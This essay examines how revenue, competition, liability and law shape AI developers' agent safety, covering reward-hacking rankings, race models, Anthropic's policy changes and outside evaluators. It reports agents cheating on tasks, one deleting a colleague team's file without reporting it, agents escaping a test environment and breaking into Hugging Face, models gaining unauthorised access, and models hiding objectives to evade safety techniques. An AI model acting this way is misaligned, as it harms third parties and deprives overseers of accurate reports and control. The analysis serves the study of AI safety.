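In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan gave buyers an independent comparison of how agents behave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five attempts at each version. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

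| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the seven with the lowest fraud rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Chance could easily explain the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%, but not the difference between 1% and 50%.

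The ranking fits the idea that buyers reward trustworthy agents. OpenAI and Anthropic depend most on selling agents to businesses. Programmers soon stop using an agent that passes tests by deleting them, so both companies have a strong commercial reason to train this behaviour out.

But the results don't prove that customers' demands caused it. Google released two Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, within a week of each other, yet Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Something besides Google's business model must therefore matter, perhaps the size of the models or how Google trained them. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also an older and cheaper model than Neon. OpenAI and Anthropic may simply have more experience training agents for long jobs.

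Low scores on this test also don't rule out serious incidents. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic reported three cases that month in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than the models involved in July, and their low rates may partly reflect what the companies learned from those incidents.

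Gray Swan hopes that businesses will use the tracker when they choose a model. If they do, a developer whose agent cheats in half of its runs will lose sales, and reducing that rate will be worth more than the extra training costs. This pressure should be strongest when the buyer suffers the damage. The team that lost its file in Gray Swan's scenario worked alongside the agent's user and would have complained to the same managers. If the file had belonged to a stranger on the internet, the buyer might never have heard about the loss.

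## How revenue affects companies' safety commitments, and what pushes back

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind, citing competition as one reason. Nine months later it still delayed a new model. Both decisions depended on whether a company can be careful without losing too much ground to rivals that may be less careful. Researchers had modelled this problem long before anyone sold AI agents.

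### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

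Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which has probability 1/n when there are n equal teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, they choose complete safety.

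Extra rivals reduce caution because they make each team less likely to win, and so less likely to cause the disaster it is risking, while the advantage from cutting corners on safety stays the same. The table uses the paper's formulas with μ set to 2, so skill can affect the score up to twice as much as safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows anyone's skill | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
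|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing more about skill makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble on safety, and a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams can make the race safer in one situation, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble then, and they rarely beat many opponents. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

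In the model, no customer pays more for a safer product, and no court or regulator punishes a careless team. The race ends with one winner, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing agents every quarter and either can lose the lead and regain it. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but Claude Code's auto mode seems to have made an agent both faster and safer. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every team the same level of enmity. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for real companies, but the incentive behind them could still apply wherever being first is worth a lot.

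### What cooperation needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing at OpenAI, were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer all of them to be careful but fears being the only one. They also questioned the value of being first, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the race may have no definite end.

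They name five conditions that help companies cooperate. To see how these work, suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back a risky agent. If both hold back, each gains $10 million. If only one holds back, it loses $20 million and the other gains $5 million. If both release, neither gains or loses anything. Holding back has the higher expected return only if a developer is more than 80% confident that the other will do the same.

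| Condition | Change to the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | None, since trust is the confidence itself | 80% |
| Larger shared gains | Each gains $20 million if both hold back | 57% |
| Less exposure | Holding back alone costs $10 million | 67% |
| Less advantage from defecting | Releasing alone gains nothing | 67% |
| Larger shared losses | Each loses $10 million if both release | 67% |

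Together, the last four changes make holding back the better choice even for a developer that has almost no confidence in its rival. A law that binds both companies can bring about several of these changes at once.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and reward those who meet safety standards. Openness about safety can ease the pressure to hurry, because a developer learns that its rivals really do test their agents. More information increased the danger in the race model because it showed developers how close their rivals were in capability.

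### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

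Anthropic (2026) removed that commitment in version 3.0, announced on February 24. The company said the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that Anthropic had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that promising to pause alone made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

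Anthropic claimed that if it paused alone, it would hurt the company and make the world less safe. The first claim is easy to believe. The second depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would take its place, and on its presence at the frontier making them more careful. In the race model, when nobody knows anyone's skill and one of five teams withdraws, the risk in the table's second row falls from 60% to 50%. But all the teams in that case choose the same level of safety, so the model can't show what happens when the most careful one leaves.

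According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, Anthropic replaced the promise with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases, and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. An outside rater had already downgraded Anthropic's safety policy to its "weak" category, and it lowered the grade again in October 2025. The essay notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month of the change. That timing is suggestive, but the company's stated reasons would have applied without a funding round. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion, includes a broader accusation that Anthropic's leaders had quietly weakened several commitments and lobbied against strong regulation.

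Critics have a good case against this particular change. A promise to pause matters only when a company would lose a lot by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because competition had increased what it would lose. But Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it is better for a company that expects to break a promise to say so beforehand.

The nonbinding goals have had at least some practical effect. Anthropic has a bug bounty, a programme that pays outside participants for finding flaws. One goal was to build an internal system that would match all of them at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, after a comparison covering its biological weapons safeguards. The company judged its own success, and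 the work did not concern what agents do with their tools.

By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four times in less than five months, bringing it to version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026). Frequent revisions let the company make corrections quickly, but they also make it harder for customers or critics to hold the company to any one version.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had already allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. It is uncertain whether the clause is still in force in late 2026. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could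 lower standards across the industry, though having to announce the change would embarrass each company that made it. Anthropic added an appendix on commitments related to competitors to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### A short delay and two proposals for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the delay applied to the general release of new advanced models. Delaying a release doesn't by itself stop a company from training the model further or using it internally.

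At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the six-week delay costs roughly $0.8 billion. That is a significant loss, but six weeks is only about half of Raschka's estimate of how far the best open-weight models trailed the leaders.

Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought that an agent that hacked strangers would cost more than a short delay, or may have taken the announcement as a sign that the model was unusually capable. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which, but it is some evidence against the idea that public shareholders will punish any caution.

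OpenAI and Anthropic both want limits that would apply to more than one company. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Under the proposal, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

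*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

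Whether a limit affects agents could depend on which measure it uses. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Agents learn many of their skills this way, so a developer could stay within the limit while making its agents far better at running commands and finding passwords.

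Shared limits would reduce what a company loses to competitors by being careful, but they could also protect the two leaders' positions, so smaller companies have reason to distrust them. A voluntary agreement between two competitors also leaves out everyone else, including the makers of open-weight models. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. The six-week delay shows slightly more restraint than that conclusion implies, but a year's delay would be a very different test.

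### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus contains about 69,800 words of risk warnings, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic admits that its success depends on having the best models and that this could conflict with its safety practices. It warns that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. If that happened, the company would have to either delay the model and lose sales or release it with weaker protection.

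Anthropic also admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around some of them, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company says its models have become better at evading certain safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment. Because the company relies on these models for a growing share of its code and research, including safety research, a flaw in today's agent could weaken the tests of the next one.

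Shareholders can sue a company for not disclosing a danger it knew about, so lawyers include as many warnings as they can. These warnings don't oblige Anthropic to change its agents, but they make it harder for its executives to claim later that nobody saw a problem coming.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Customers who broke Anthropic's rules supplied an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion. This is a rare estimate of what enforcing a safety policy could cost a company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) explains that the figure covers sales made before Anthropic limited or ended those customers' access. Anthropic records revenue as it provides a service, so it can earn money from an account for weeks before noticing a violation.

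Anthropic says customers it flagged accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue, and it repeated the figure after amending its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Losing all of these customers would have cost it $0.9–1.2 billion in the third quarter, more than its price cuts did. Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September and expects the share to shrink, but the estimate could rise as better monitoring finds violations that earlier checks missed. Customers who lose access can also return with new accounts.

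Enforcement on this scale changes what agents do, because Anthropic stops serving some of the people who give them harmful jobs. But the figure combines breaches of the usage policy with breaches of commercial terms, which bar customers from building competing products. Anthropic would want to enforce those terms even if it cared only about profit. Without separate figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much income it is giving up for safety.

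### Who can overrule shareholders

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to release a model sooner. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic also divides voting power among five classes of shares.

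| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

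The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a competent governing body but not a specialist in AI safety. Many of the people who could overrule it joined Anthropic because of safety, but they also have a lot of money in its shares.

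The voting structure therefore allows the founders to be careful but doesn't require them to be. They can also feel financial pressure without shareholders winning a vote, because Anthropic has to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, and this would be much harder if its share price collapsed.

### Liability and insurance

Askell and colleagues identify three outside reasons for a company to make safe products: customers who prefer them, courts that make it pay for harm, and regulators. Customers can get companies to change their agents, as the banks did when they made Anthropic redesign its data storage, but they do this mostly to protect themselves. In 2019 it was unclear who would be liable for an autonomous system's failures.

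Even under perfect liability law, a company could have too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, because its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $2.5 billion of harm a year, so society would gain from it. But at the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic sought in November, it would save shareholders an average of at most $0.7 billion a year, which is less than it costs.

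Insurance often helps with losses that one company can't cover alone, and insurers can encourage safer product design by charging more when precautions are missing. Factory owners install sprinklers partly for this reason. An insurer could charge less for agents that run in a sandbox. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warns no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve protection against leaked records and deleted files than against the worst outcomes.

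Lawsuits by US states have so far concentrated on chatbots. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. A judgment or settlement could force OpenAI to redesign ChatGPT, and the changes might also apply to agents in the same app. But the cases don't address who is liable when an agent empties a bank account or breaks into someone else's server.

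### Outside evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI says it can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

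METR has used such access to contradict part of a developer's account. In its October review, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and concluded, from examples withheld from the public, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

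An embedded evaluator who finds a weak monitor can give engineers something specific to fix, which makes embedded evaluation one of the better ways for oversight to influence agent design. But evaluators can't stop a release, and the developers who chose to give them access could end it after a damaging report. Amodei's proposal to write embedded evaluators into law would help protect that access, because a company could then no longer remove them on its own.

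### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. GovAI notes that the California and New York laws built on company frameworks such as Anthropic's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main requirements.

| State | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
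|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The fine alone won't change how it builds agents, though the publicity and the risk of a second violation might.

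These laws mostly require documents and reports. California's also penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, so a promise about monitoring agents can become enforceable. This also gives developers a reason to promise less, for example by describing a pause as a goal rather than a commitment, so that carrying on would not break the framework. Anthropic removed its pledge less than two months after the Californian law took effect, but its stated reasons were competition and weak regulation, and there is no evidence that the law was also a reason.

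The Illinois audits could affect how agents are designed if auditors check whether monitors and permission limits work in practice. If they check only whether a company followed its own policy, a developer with a vague policy will pass easily. A minimum standard for every developer would do more to counter competitive pressure, because it would stop careful companies from losing customers to careless ones.

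### When the government threatens sales

The US government has twice put Anthropic's sales at risk far more directly than any state law has. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, even though an executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

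A developer that can lose its best products for almost three weeks has a powerful reason to strengthen them before release, but it needs to know what the government will object to. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security company Veracode, who signed a letter against taking the models offline. He argued that people will always find a way around a useful model's restrictions, and that the government would normally tell the company about a flaw and let it fix the problem. He also said there was nothing "open and public" about how officials were deciding. Defenders, who had been using the models to find weaknesses in their own software, lost them too.

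Anthropic's accounts don't show what the withdrawal cost. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but it might have grown faster without the withdrawal, and customers could have used older Claude models in the meantime. The threat to sales was real, but the case doesn't show that it improved any safeguard.

Anthropic was punished in its dispute with the Pentagon for keeping a limit on how its models could be used. It refused to let the government use them for every lawful purpose, because this would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Customers might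 delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

In August a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

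Anthropic kept its restrictions despite the threat, which is better evidence of commitment than any published policy. But Anthropic could afford to, because its revenue grew almost twelvefold over the year to the third quarter. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might have given in.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect agents more than the lost contracts. Its majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Developers use that ability to block dangerous requests, update monitors and cut off customers who break the rules. If government buyers start to see this control as a defect, developers that want their business will have a reason to sell them agents that the developers can no longer restrain.
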